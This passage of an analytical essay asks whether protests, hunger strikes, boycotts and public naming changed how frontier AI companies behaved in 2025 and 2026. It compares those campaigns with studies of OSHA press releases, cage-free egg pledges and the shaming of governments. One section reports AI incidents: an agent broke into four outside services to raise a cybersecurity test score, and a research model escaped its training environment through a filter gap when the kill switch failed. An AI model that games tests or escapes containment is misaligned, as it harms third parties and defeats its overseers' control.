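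Frontier developers have rarely come this close to crediting their critics. But the attorneys general could have taken OpenAI to court, and Elon Musk was already suing the company over the same plan, so publicity was only part of the pressure. The critics also didn't get everything they wanted. That October, OpenAI completed a different restructuring that removed the limit on its investors' profits.

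The best-known customer boycott followed OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in late February 2026, just after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. A group called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It soon counted 1.5 million participants, including people who had only signed up or shared its message. OpenAI kept the contract, but within days Sam Altman said the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added a clause against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

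The speed of the change suggests that public anger mattered, although OpenAI's own employees had also objected. The boycott was easy to join because customers could switch to Claude, made by the company that had just refused. This is also a weakness for anyone worried about extinction, because a customer who moves from one frontier developer to another may influence a contract but still funds more powerful AI.

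Meta changed a policy even faster. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after the story appeared. The case fits Trippenbach and colleagues' finding that messages about children move Americans more than messages about extinction, though the rules had nothing to do with catastrophe.

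In each of these cases, the company could make the change without slowing its research, and someone other than its critics had the power to hurt it. When people asked companies to stop, usually neither was true.

### Demands to stop

In September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei to stop developing frontier AI, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Reichstadter ended the fast after 30 days, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026), and Anthropic continued to develop frontier AI.

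Reichstadter's protest inspired Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, to fast for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office. Trazzi made a smaller demand than Reichstadter, asking Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if every other major company did too. In January 2026, an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused, and he said he thought so. Nobody has shown that the hunger strike influenced his answer. The answer also didn't require DeepMind to change anything, because the other companies weren't about to stop.

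Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. He set eight conditions, any one of which would end it. Some would require drastic changes by Anthropic, such as halting all AI development and putting at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. Others don't depend on the company. He would also end the strike if California or the federal government used executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement, if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, or if he decided his time would be better spent on something else.

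Anthropic could meet one of Callender's conditions in a day. He would go home if the company put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. Anthropic had already told investors that AI could pose an existential risk, so he was asking it to tell its customers much the same thing. The company didn't immediately respond to Davis's questions, and Pho found Callender still fasting on 2 December.

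A company has reason to treat investors and customers differently, because a warning in a prospectus helps protect it from lawsuits by investors, while a warning in the product might drive customers away. Giving in to a hunger striker could also encourage more hunger strikes, and Callender had already said he would take the same demand to OpenAI next. He expected embarrassment to work, and said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for more than 40 days, according to Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*.

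Larger groups have protested for shorter periods. On 10 August 2026 more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the climate group Sunrise Movement organized the action with QuitGPT. The students' signs accused OpenAI of buying senators, and the two groups' joint campaign called on politicians to "Dump Big Tech". The students talked about jobs, drinking water and elections, so their demand to politicians wasn't really a demand to stop AI.

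The October rally at OpenAI's headquarters did include that demand. About two dozen people came, as part of a walkout in 50 American cities, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). The organizer was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded by climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and labor unions. Some signs were about data centers' water use. Three days later, OpenAI published an account of how it had resumed frontier training.

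On 19 November more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic as its shares began trading. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned in September, was among them, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). David Krueger, who had initiated the 2023 extinction statement that named no company, gave a speech. In New York, police arrested at least four people at the Nasdaq building. According to Wilkins's *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the New York group was mainly worried about pension funds losing money on Anthropic's shares and about the military's use of Claude.

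Investors didn't seem troubled by the protest. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and they ended the day at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Draws San Francisco Protest Over Human Control of AI* (2026). The shares had opened at $111.50, but there is no reason to attribute the fall to the protest.

| Began | Target | People on site | Demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Reichstadter | Stop developing frontier AI | He ended his fast after 30 days, and Anthropic continued |
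| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Trazzi | Promise to stop if all other major companies do | Hassabis expressed support for a universal pause four months later |
| 10 August 2026 | OpenAI, Washington | More than 30 | That politicians "Dump Big Tech" | Police arrested 13 after two hours |
| 20 October 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | About two dozen | A pause, and rules from Congress | OpenAI described how it had resumed training |
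| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | More than 100 | A ban on recursive self-improvement | About four arrests, and a training delay announced 11 days later |
| 23 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Callender, joined by a second striker | Any one of eight conditions | No immediate comment from Anthropic |

In November, Public Citizen and three other organizations sued five companies under California's unfair competition law, asking for an order to stop further development of the most advanced models. *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Public Citizen had already attacked the industry in August for warning of cyberattacks after helping to block regulation. A judge could order the companies to stop, which a hunger striker can't do, but it's much too early to know whether one will.

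### Why OpenAI paused

Two frontier developers slowed down in 2026 after protests outside their offices, but OpenAI's pauses have a more direct explanation than the protests.

In the summer, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into accounts at four outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It was trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August, the company said it had paused for two weeks and announced new monitoring tools, which are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious behavior (Fortune, 2026). If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they have to pause the training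 run or test.

The students had occupied the lobby in Washington eight days before that announcement. But they hadn't asked for a pause, and the break-in had already happened.

On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment by finding a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October and, according to TechSpot, linked the pause to the escape in its incident report.

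OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company then built an offline environment and had its strongest models attack it. The models found new routes to the internet and ways out of hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to keep programs contained. OpenAI paused after a technical failure, spent the pause repairing it, and started again. Protesters could have affected how much the company worried about its reputation, but the technical failure is enough to explain the pause.

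### Why Anthropic delayed its next model

Anthropic is a harder case, because it said that no incident had prompted it to delay its next model. On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would begin in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety and security, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

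The announcement came on the eighth day of Callender's hunger strike and 11 days after the protest at the share sale. But Amodei presented his essay as the second part of one from September that had already called for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had also suggested in June that the leading developers might slow down or pause together, if each could show that it had done so. So the idea didn't originate with the November protests, though they could still have influenced when Anthropic announced the delay or how long the delay was.

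Earlier protests are harder to rule out as an influence. Reichstadter had fasted outside the same building a year before, and hundreds of people had marched there in July. Amodei's position seems to have changed in the meantime, since he said in 2025 that he was "not at all an advocate" of pausing the technology. But over the same period, AI became much more capable and several companies' models broke into real systems, which would have been reason enough to reconsider.

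If public pressure contributed, it may have worked through employees. In July, more than 1,100 people at frontier developers, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that in early September Anthropic mentioned that many of its employees had signed, and that it promised to say more about its own contribution.

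This is roughly what Holly Elmore hoped for when she tried to make AI company employees less comfortable with their work. Callender also says that the Anthropic employees he talked to outside were sympathetic, according to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026). But employees who watch a model misbehave every day would know about it without the protests. Leo Gao, a signer who works at OpenAI, compared the expected surge in AI capabilities to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". None of the signers seems to have said that a campaign changed their mind.

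LessWrong members suggested several other explanations in the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). One thought that Chinese companies had fallen further behind, which made a pause less risky, and that the US government had become more interested in keeping the models from being stolen. Another asked whether the pause was just safety-washing, since Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and been about to spend the next few weeks on later stages anyway. A third replied that somebody would probably expose a fake pause, now that Amodei had announced it so publicly.

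A company moved by protesters might also refuse to say so, since admitting it would show everyone that protests work, so its stated reasons are incomplete evidence. But campaigners could use this argument to claim credit for any safety measure a company takes, so they need more specific evidence, such as an internal message that mentions them.

The pauses were short, whatever caused them. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI may advance, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In August, Axios had already written of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping" (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the early slowdowns a good first step, but told Fortune that the world needs predictable pacing that outsiders can verify, "not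 just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length could set Anthropic back considerably against its competitors. Those competitors could also easily cancel the benefit to everyone else by doing the work instead.

### What reached legislators

Many of the recent campaigns were really aimed at governments. Irreplaceable wants Congress to pass legislation. Callender asked Californians to call Governor Newsom's office and request a special session on recursive self-improvement. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, said at the time of Anthropic's share sale that governments should intervene when a company admits its technology could endanger lives.

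The open letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest sign that a campaign reached legislators. In it, 60 British parliamentarians took up PauseAI's complaint about Google's late documents and publicly accused the company of breaking its promise. They didn't pass a law, but they treated the broken promise as a matter for legislators. Hawley's investigation of Meta went further, although he was responding to Reuters' reporting, not an organized campaign.

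Naming also played some part in Senator Bernie Sanders's promise of a bill to pause AI development, which he made after Coxon resigned and criticized Anthropic and OpenAI. But Coxon had worked for one of the two companies, and a senator can quote an insider more easily than a protester.

The employees' statement was also addressed to the US government, but it accused nobody. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a country. Critics complained that the signers were asking the government to stop work that their own companies could stop themselves. The signers could reply that their competitors would carry on.

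Legislators also hear from the companies' supporters. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that a network of political funds called Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it supports candidates who favor the AI industry's agenda. Two dozen protesters outside an office have very little influence by comparison, unless politicians believe that many voters agree with them.

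### What campaigners doubt about their own tactics

The same article covers disagreements among the campaigners. Elmore said PauseAI US's protests were often very small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Trazzi had found a short PauseAI protest so easy to ignore that he decided to fast instead. He said you put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying".

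The writer Anton Leicht worried that annoying campaigners could hurt other people's work. He argued that a mass movement would drift towards simplistic proposals, and that politicians would associate serious AI safety organizations with "perceived crackpot protesters". In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat by an activist. PauseAI and Stop AI, another protest group, condemned violence afterwards.

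Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, was wary of a broad coalition. He expected it to attract passionate people who misunderstand the problem, and gave the argument over data centers' water use as an example. The signs at OpenAI a year later suggest that he was right about who would come. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US disagreed, saying that his group welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they support its proposed solution. But he was determined to avoid the partisan divisions seen over climate change.

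Protests that combine different complaints about AI draw more people, but a company can't easily work out what would satisfy the protesters. After the October rally, OpenAI could have met one of the complaints by cutting its water use, without making its models any less dangerous. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thought that different groups could use different tactics as long as they agreed on one overall goal, as climate activists have. But she wasn't sure that critics of AI could agree on a goal.

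Rogers did give an example of an unpopular protest that seems to have helped. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes, and later concluded that it had failed. Her organization credits it with drawing enough attention to insulation for more moderate groups to win real policy changes. If AI protests work the same way, whether the hunger strikers' own demands were met is a poor measure of their effect. But almost any later success by a moderate group could then be credited to the protesters, so the theory is hard to disprove.

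### Whether smaller demands really do better

In the cases from 2025 and 2026, companies published missing documents within about six weeks and changed particular rules or contracts within days or weeks. No company agreed to stop because protesters asked it to. This is what you would expect if companies weigh how much giving in would hurt them against how much bad publicity would.

How much a demand would burden the company seems to explain the responses better than how radical it sounds, though the explanation isn't perfect. Anthropic hasn't agreed to Callender's warning label, which would be far less of a burden than a halt. Trazzi asked about stopping altogether, and Hassabis later said more or less what Trazzi had wanted, because the condition meant that saying it committed him to little.

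News coverage could also produce much of this pattern by itself. Suppose companies grant one in ten demands of any size, and campaigners make 100 small demands and 10 large ones. Companies then grant 10 small demands and one large one. Reporters cover all 10 large demands, because a hunger strike is news on its first day. But they cover only the 10 small demands that succeeded, because an email asking for a safety document is rarely news unless the company acts on it. Someone reading the coverage would see every small demand succeed and nine out of ten large ones fail, although companies had granted both kinds at the same rate.

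These numbers are invented, and companies surely find small demands easier to grant. But the successful campaigns in this record are easy to find partly because they succeeded, and some of the changes might have happened anyway. Google may have always intended to publish its report once Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer experimental. In that case, the criticism at most got the report published sooner.

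Large demands also take longer to win. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade, but that campaign founded its committee in 1787 and took twenty years to win the law that ended the trade. After its first year or two, it would have looked like a failure. The AI campaigners say they probably have less than twenty years.

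## What studies of public shaming found in other fields

Nobody knows what AI companies would have done in 2025 and 2026 without pressure from campaigners. Researchers who study shaming in other fields sometimes have a better comparison. The best one comes from American workplaces, where for several years a government agency publicly named many employers whose fines reached a certain sum but seldom named those whose fines fell just short.

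### Naming unsafe employers

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fines employers for hazards such as missing guardrails, but it can inspect only a tiny share of workplaces each year. In May 2009, its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever the fines from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases went to local newspapers and trade magazines, described the violations, and implied that the employer was endangering its workers.

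The economist Matthew Johnson used this threshold in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) to measure the effect of publicity. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, whereas comparing all the named employers with all the others would be misleading because the named ones had committed worse violations. OSHA also kept the threshold secret, so employers had no reason to aim for one side of it. If safety improves abruptly at the threshold, publicity is the most likely reason.

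Johnson looked mainly at other workplaces in the same industry near the fined one, using OSHA's inspections over the next three years. At those within 5 kilometers, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection if the fined employer was just above the threshold than if it was just below. But OSHA's offices didn't follow the rule strictly, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only about 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of a release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, compared with an average of 2.3 without one.

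The effect was weaker over larger areas, as Johnson reports in the study's appendix. Each row of this table includes the workplaces in the rows above it.

| Distance from the named workplace | Average violations per inspection | Reduction after a press release | Reduction in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 km | 2.3 | 1.68 | 73% |
| Up to 10 km | 2.3 | 0.84 | 37% |
| Up to 25 km | 2.2 | 0.81 | 37% |
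| Up to 50 km | 2.2 | 0.66 | 30% |

The 73% figure is imprecise. With a 95% margin of error, the reduction within 5 kilometers could be as small as 0.4 violations or large enough to eliminate them all.

Johnson also calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. He explained the calculation to the trade magazine Safety+Health for its article *Regulation by Shaming*. In the three years after a release, OSHA makes about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 kilometers and finds 30% fewer violations. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. Multiplying 311 by 30% and dividing by 48% gives 194, which is close to 210 given that the inputs are rounded.

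With the margin of error in the 30% included, the same calculation gives a range of about 50 to 340 inspections. In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) put the number at "at least 40". The comparison also favors press releases, because it counts their effect on neighboring workplaces but counts an inspection's effect only on the workplace inspected. And OSHA had to inspect an employer and fine it heavily before issuing a release. It's safer to conclude that one release did as much as dozens of inspections, and perhaps hundreds.

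In Johnson's data, the effect lasted for three years and was about as large in the third year as in the first six months, although Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, doubted that it would last. The Trump administration dropped the policy.

The evidence is weaker for the employers that OSHA named. Those just above the threshold had 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections. But a press release can change which workplaces get inspected, for example by prompting workers to complain. When Johnson left out inspections that followed a complaint, a referral or an accident, the difference shrank to 0.64, which could easily be due to chance.

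The best evidence is that naming one employer made its neighbors more careful, which is reassuring for anyone worried about displacement. However, those neighbors were subject to the same law and could expect a press release of their own. A developer that takes over a competitor's abandoned AI research usually breaks no law and may attract no criticism.

Publicity also seems to have worked only where workers could use it. A press release led to 1.77 fewer violations at workplaces within 10 kilometers in areas where unions were strong, but made no difference where they were weak. Johnson found the same contrast between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions. He concludes that employers improved safety to avoid costly demands from their workers. Places with strong unions differ in other ways too, so the role of unions is less certain than the main result. But it fits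 what happened at Google, whose employees won more in 2018, when they were better organized and harder to replace, than in 2026.

### Campaigns for cage-free eggs

Animal welfare groups, unlike OSHA, cannot fine companies. They have still persuaded more than 3,000 food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs, according to Open Philanthropy, which has funded many of these campaigns. Some groups negotiate privately, while others use petitions, protests and bad publicity against companies that refuse.

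By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free egg pledges due by the end of 2024, which covered 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*. But more than 1,000 other pledges were due in 2025. By February 2026, companies had fulfilled only 64% of all pledges due by the end of 2025, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*. If about 1,150 pledges were due earlier and about 1,000 in 2025, companies had met only about a third of the 2025 pledges. This is a rough estimate, and some companies may simply be late. Still, judging the campaigns by the 92% figure in mid-2025 would have been too optimistic, because it excluded pledges with later deadlines.

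Many companies have also kept their promises in some countries and not in others. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from animal advocates, lists ten multinationals that promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 but haven't confirmed doing so in Asia. The hotel company IHG reports that 99.2% of its American hotels were aligned with its pledge in 2025, and none in Greater China. Unilever reports using only cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7%. The campaigners praised Unilever's efforts in August 2025, but by 2026 the company had said it would end its worldwide pledge, and The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS* listed it among six brands "walking away" from their commitments.

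It's harder to say how much of the progress the campaigns caused. In the United States, the share of hens living outside cages rose from 6% in 2015 to about 46%, but ten states also banned cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens. Rethink Priorities' *The impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on animal welfare standards* attempts to separate the effect of pledges from that of laws, using data from 44 countries over 13 years. Each additional pledge in a country was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens living cage-free, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.06. At that rate, 16 pledges that Canadian companies made in 2017 would have affected nearly 147,000 hens. The researchers, who had both worked for The Humane League's research arm, said they had moderate confidence in the result.

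These studies measured how pledges affect hens, but not whether campaigns produce the pledges. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, found in 2018 that many large companies made their pledges right after a campaign against them, that some announced them jointly with the campaigners, and that the pledges stopped when campaigning did. This is decent evidence that campaigns produce pledges, but companies might have been about to change anyway when they conceded. Faunalytics notes that nobody has a full record of which companies campaigners approached, when, and how, so the failures are hard to count.

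Companies have been much worse at keeping a more demanding pledge, the Better Chicken Commitment. Signatories promise to buy chickens from slower-growing breeds that have more space, better housing and a less painful slaughter, and to have someone outside the company check. By February 2026, companies had fulfilled only 6% of the pledges due by the end of 2025, and 76% of the companies hadn't reported any progress. Faunalytics puts the extra cost of production at 6% to 22% for these chickens and at least 8% to 19% for cage-free eggs, so cost doesn't obviously explain the difference. But campaigners started later on chickens, and a company has to make five changes instead of one. Chicken is also some of these companies' main product, while most food companies use eggs as one ingredient among many.

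### When giving in is cheaper than resisting

The success with eggs led one EA Forum member to argue that AI campaigners should copy the animal groups. When the post appeared, AI safety had a few small protest groups and experts who wrote policy papers. The member thought it lacked a group like The Humane League, whose full-time staff keep up pressure on particular companies and become more confrontational if friendly meetings fail. The member suggested that donors worried about AI could pay experienced animal campaigners to help.

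The main doubt came from a commenter who had just left The Humane League's corporate campaigns to try the same approach with AI. In their experience, a company gives in when it expects resisting to cost at least as much as conceding. Switching to cage-free eggs has a limited cost, so even a moderate campaign can make switching cheaper than resisting. But competition from chatbots had alarmed Google even though it had more than 90% of the web search market. If falling slightly behind in AI is that costly, no ordinary campaign could make serious safety measures cheaper than resisting.

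The author replied that campaigners could exploit the race, because even a small delay would badly hurt a company in it. The commenter agreed and became less certain of the objection.

To illustrate the limits of this reply with invented figures, suppose a month's lead is worth $100 million to a developer, and a campaign would do $50 million of damage to its reputation. A safety report that delays a release by a week costs the company about $25 million, so the company publishes it. A six-month pause costs $600 million, so the company refuses to pause. If a month's lead is instead worth $1 billion, the report costs about $250 million, and the company refuses that too. Campaigners who could also disrupt its work for about six days would still get the report. The reply therefore works for small demands, but campaigners seeking a long pause would have to disrupt the company's work for nearly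 as long as the pause itself, which in this example means almost six months.

Research on boycotts also suggests that reputation matters. In 2008 the sociologist Brayden King published a study of newspaper-reported boycotts of American companies. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott got a lot of national media attention, especially if their reputation had already declined. By this reasoning, publicity about the 1.5 million people QuitGPT counted may have mattered more to OpenAI than the lost subscriptions. But King's sample leaves out boycotts that newspapers didn't cover, so the average boycott probably succeeds less often than the ones he studied.

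The EA Forum author also studied the American anti-abortion movement and found some evidence that boycotting everything a company sells works better than boycotting one type of product from every company. By that reasoning, Microsoft would be an easier target over its search engine's chatbot than OpenAI over ChatGPT, because customers could also boycott Microsoft products that have nothing to do with AI. The threat to boycott KAIST had the same advantage, since it covered the whole university.

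### Shaming governments

Governments, like frontier AI developers, can be too powerful for their critics to punish directly, and they can change one kind of conduct while continuing another. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She recorded whether Amnesty International, two Western news magazines or the UN's human rights commission had publicly criticized each country. She then looked at what happened to political terror, such as murder and torture by the state, and to the denial of political rights, for example through unfair elections.

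Governments often improved political rights after the criticism by holding elections or passing new laws. They rarely stopped the terror, and sometimes it increased. Hafner-Burton gives two reasons. Some governments could change a law more easily than they could control their own police or militias. Others allowed an election to satisfy foreign critics, then beat or killed opponents to make sure they won.

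Shaming may not have caused all of this, because critics don't choose countries at random. In 2000, only three of the eleven countries with the worst terror were among Amnesty's ten main targets, which also included the United States and the United Kingdom. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this selection using research on what attracts criticism. The political scientist Jack Snyder (2019) still considered the evidence on shaming mixed and causation hard to sort out.

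Her first explanation applies easily to AI. A developer can publish a safety report whenever it likes, but it may not know how to make a very powerful model safe, however much it is shamed. Her second would mean that a company publishes reports as cover for taking more risks. That's possible, and critics who use the word "safety-washing" suspect it, but there is no good evidence that any frontier developer has done this deliberately. In either case, campaigners couldn't tell whether the risk had fallen by counting reports alone.

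A study described in OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* found that shaming by human rights organizations did not improve governments' conduct by itself. It could have a powerful effect when the country had its own human rights groups, or when other governments and international bodies joined in. As in Johnson's result about unions, publicity worked when somebody with influence over the target could use it.

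The political scientist Rochelle Terman adds that it matters who the critic is. In an interview with UChicago News, she said that governments take criticism from allies more seriously because they want to keep the relationship. When a rival criticizes them, they can dismiss it as an attempt to damage their reputation, and their own citizens may reward them for defying it. In 2014, for example, Senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after a Chinese dissident. As Terman recalls in Public Seminar, some people in China responded by suggesting that the American embassy's address in Beijing be changed to "Snowden Street".

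Governments are more reluctant to criticize allies than rivals, so the criticism most likely to work is also the rarest. Terman says that rivals also use more inflammatory language. This makes it hard to tell whether their criticism fails because of who they are or how they phrase it. Citizens don't always defend their government against foreign criticism. In some survey experiments, people who learned of such criticism became more likely to disapprove of what their government was doing.

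Employees of an AI company, like citizens of a publicly shamed country, may become more loyal if outsiders attack it. The critics most like allies are the company's own staff, its investors and safety researchers who work with it. Competitors and people who want the company to close are more like rivals. Terman's rule isn't a perfect guide, though, since a competitor's researcher was among those who criticized xAI before it published its missing report on Grok 4.

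### Two demands on an AI company

In these studies, shaming works best when the target can comply without giving up much, when outsiders can check whether it has complied, when it has a reputation to lose and when the critic is credible. All four conditions favor a demand to publish a safety document over a demand to stop building AGI, though not always for the same reason.

Publishing a safety document is far easier for a developer than stopping development, though the document may contain an embarrassing finding. How much a developer would lose by stopping depends partly on what its competitors do. Food companies told campaigners that they were afraid of losing ground to rivals, and a developer that stopped alone would lose far more. A law that stopped every developer would at least remove that part of the loss. Campaigners who want AGI development to end therefore have a better chance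 of persuading companies to accept a common rule than of persuading one company to stop alone.

Anyone can see whether a safety document exists, but judging whether its tests were any good takes an expert and sometimes access to the model. It is much harder to check whether a company has stopped building AGI, because people don't agree on which work counts and outsiders can't see what a company trains in its own data centers. Animal campaigners partly solved a similar problem. They wanted companies to switch to healthier breeds of chicken before anyone knew which breeds were best, so they asked companies to promise to use whatever breeds a named certifier later approved. The former Humane League campaigner wanted a similar trusted body for AI, which would approve safety tests that companies had promised in advance to run. The body could also define a pause, for instance as a limit on computing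 power, but it would need inspectors to enforce one.

How much a company's reputation is at risk depends more on the company than on what critics demand, but the demand determines whose opinion matters. Shaming works badly when the people whose respect the company needs most would think less of it for giving in. A developer that markets itself as careful looks bad to customers, recruits and regulators if it breaks a promise to publish test results, and hardly anyone would think less of it for keeping the promise. If it stopped building AGI, some of the public might admire it, but investors and many of its engineers would probably leave.

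A critic who asks a company for a document it promised doesn't need to be trusted, because anyone can check whether the document is on the company's website. The 60 British parliamentarians who complained about Google, for example, didn't have to agree that AI could kill everyone. A critic who tells a company to stop does have to convince people of that, and the company can dismiss someone who wants it gone, much as a government dismisses a rival. Insiders are harder to dismiss. OSHA had the strongest position because it inspected the workplace, documented the violations and imposed a fine before it named anyone, steps that no critic of a frontier developer can take for the risk of extinction.

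Campaigners have sometimes made a company stop selling something. The EA Forum author notes that opponents of the death penalty disrupted the supply of drugs for lethal injections. But executions were a tiny market for companies that made drugs for hospitals, so they lost little revenue by refusing to supply drugs for them. An AI campaign could look for suppliers that provide something AI developers need but earn little from selling it to them. Nvidia, the most important supplier, doesn't fit this description because it would lose a large part of its business if it stopped selling chips to AI developers.

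## When naming made matters worse

Most companies that campaigners named in 2025 and 2026 either made a small concession or carried on as before, and neither response makes AI more dangerous. People who distrust naming can point to worse outcomes, including a new rival developer, legal demands against critics and a firebomb, but it is often unclear whether naming contributed much to them.

### How fear of DeepMind led to OpenAI

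The most serious charge is that fear of one AI company led to the founding of another. In the early 2010s, people who worried about AI watched DeepMind more closely than any other developer. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (Hoffman, 2017) repeats a magazine's account of a visit by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis to Elon Musk's rocket factory. Musk said that colonizing other planets was the most important project in the world. Hassabis replied that his own was more important, because he was developing superintelligence. Musk said this was one reason people needed a refuge on Mars, and Hassabis answered that the AI would follow them there. In 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI.

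Hoffman thought this made everyone less safe. A developer with a comfortable lead can stop to check its work when it suspects it is close to something dangerous, but it loses that time if a competitor is close behind. Each team trusts itself more than the other, so each is tempted to skip safety steps to finish first, and becomes more alarmed when it sees the other hurrying. OpenAI also planned to publish its research, which would help other competitors who might care less about safety.

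He thought it more likely that neither company was working on anything relevant to superintelligence, in which case OpenAI would do harm by absorbing money and attention. Open Philanthropy had just made its largest grant ever to OpenAI, in return for a board seat. The grant was bigger than its recent grants to MIRI and three other safety groups combined.

Hoffman's less likely scenario is much closer to what happened. OpenAI became a frontier developer, and its success pushed Google to move faster. Some OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic. Musk left too, and in 2023 he started xAI, as Tong reported for Reuters. It is less certain that DeepMind would otherwise have kept its lead, because Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and other companies could have used it.

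Public naming had little to do with OpenAI's founding. Hassabis told Musk about DeepMind privately, and Musk had already been reading general warnings by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Emails from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI do show fear of a particular company. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. After OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". But these messages were private, no public campaign against DeepMind had prompted them, and the rich and ambitious men who wrote them had other reasons to start an AI company.

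Altman's reasoning should still worry campaigners, because someone who believes that a company is dangerous and that nobody can stop AI may decide to build AI first. Vicarious's investors had reasoned in a similar way in 2012. Critics at least argue against that conclusion when they ask for a rule that binds every developer, rather than saying only that a certain company can't be trusted.

### Whether a warning is free advertising

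Another objection is that calling a project dangerously powerful directs investors and ambitious engineers to it. Altman gave the best-known testimony for this in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

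Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI, although he also had a reason to tease Yudkowsky, his best-known critic. His claim was about the effect of Yudkowsky's general interest in AGI, which included years of enthusiasm about what a safe AGI could do. If the claim is true, it is evidence against generic warnings at least as much as against naming.

No study seems to have compared a developer's job applications or investment before and after critics called it dangerous. Such a study would also need to include similar developers that critics had ignored. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether Anthropic's warning to investors helped or hurt its share sale.

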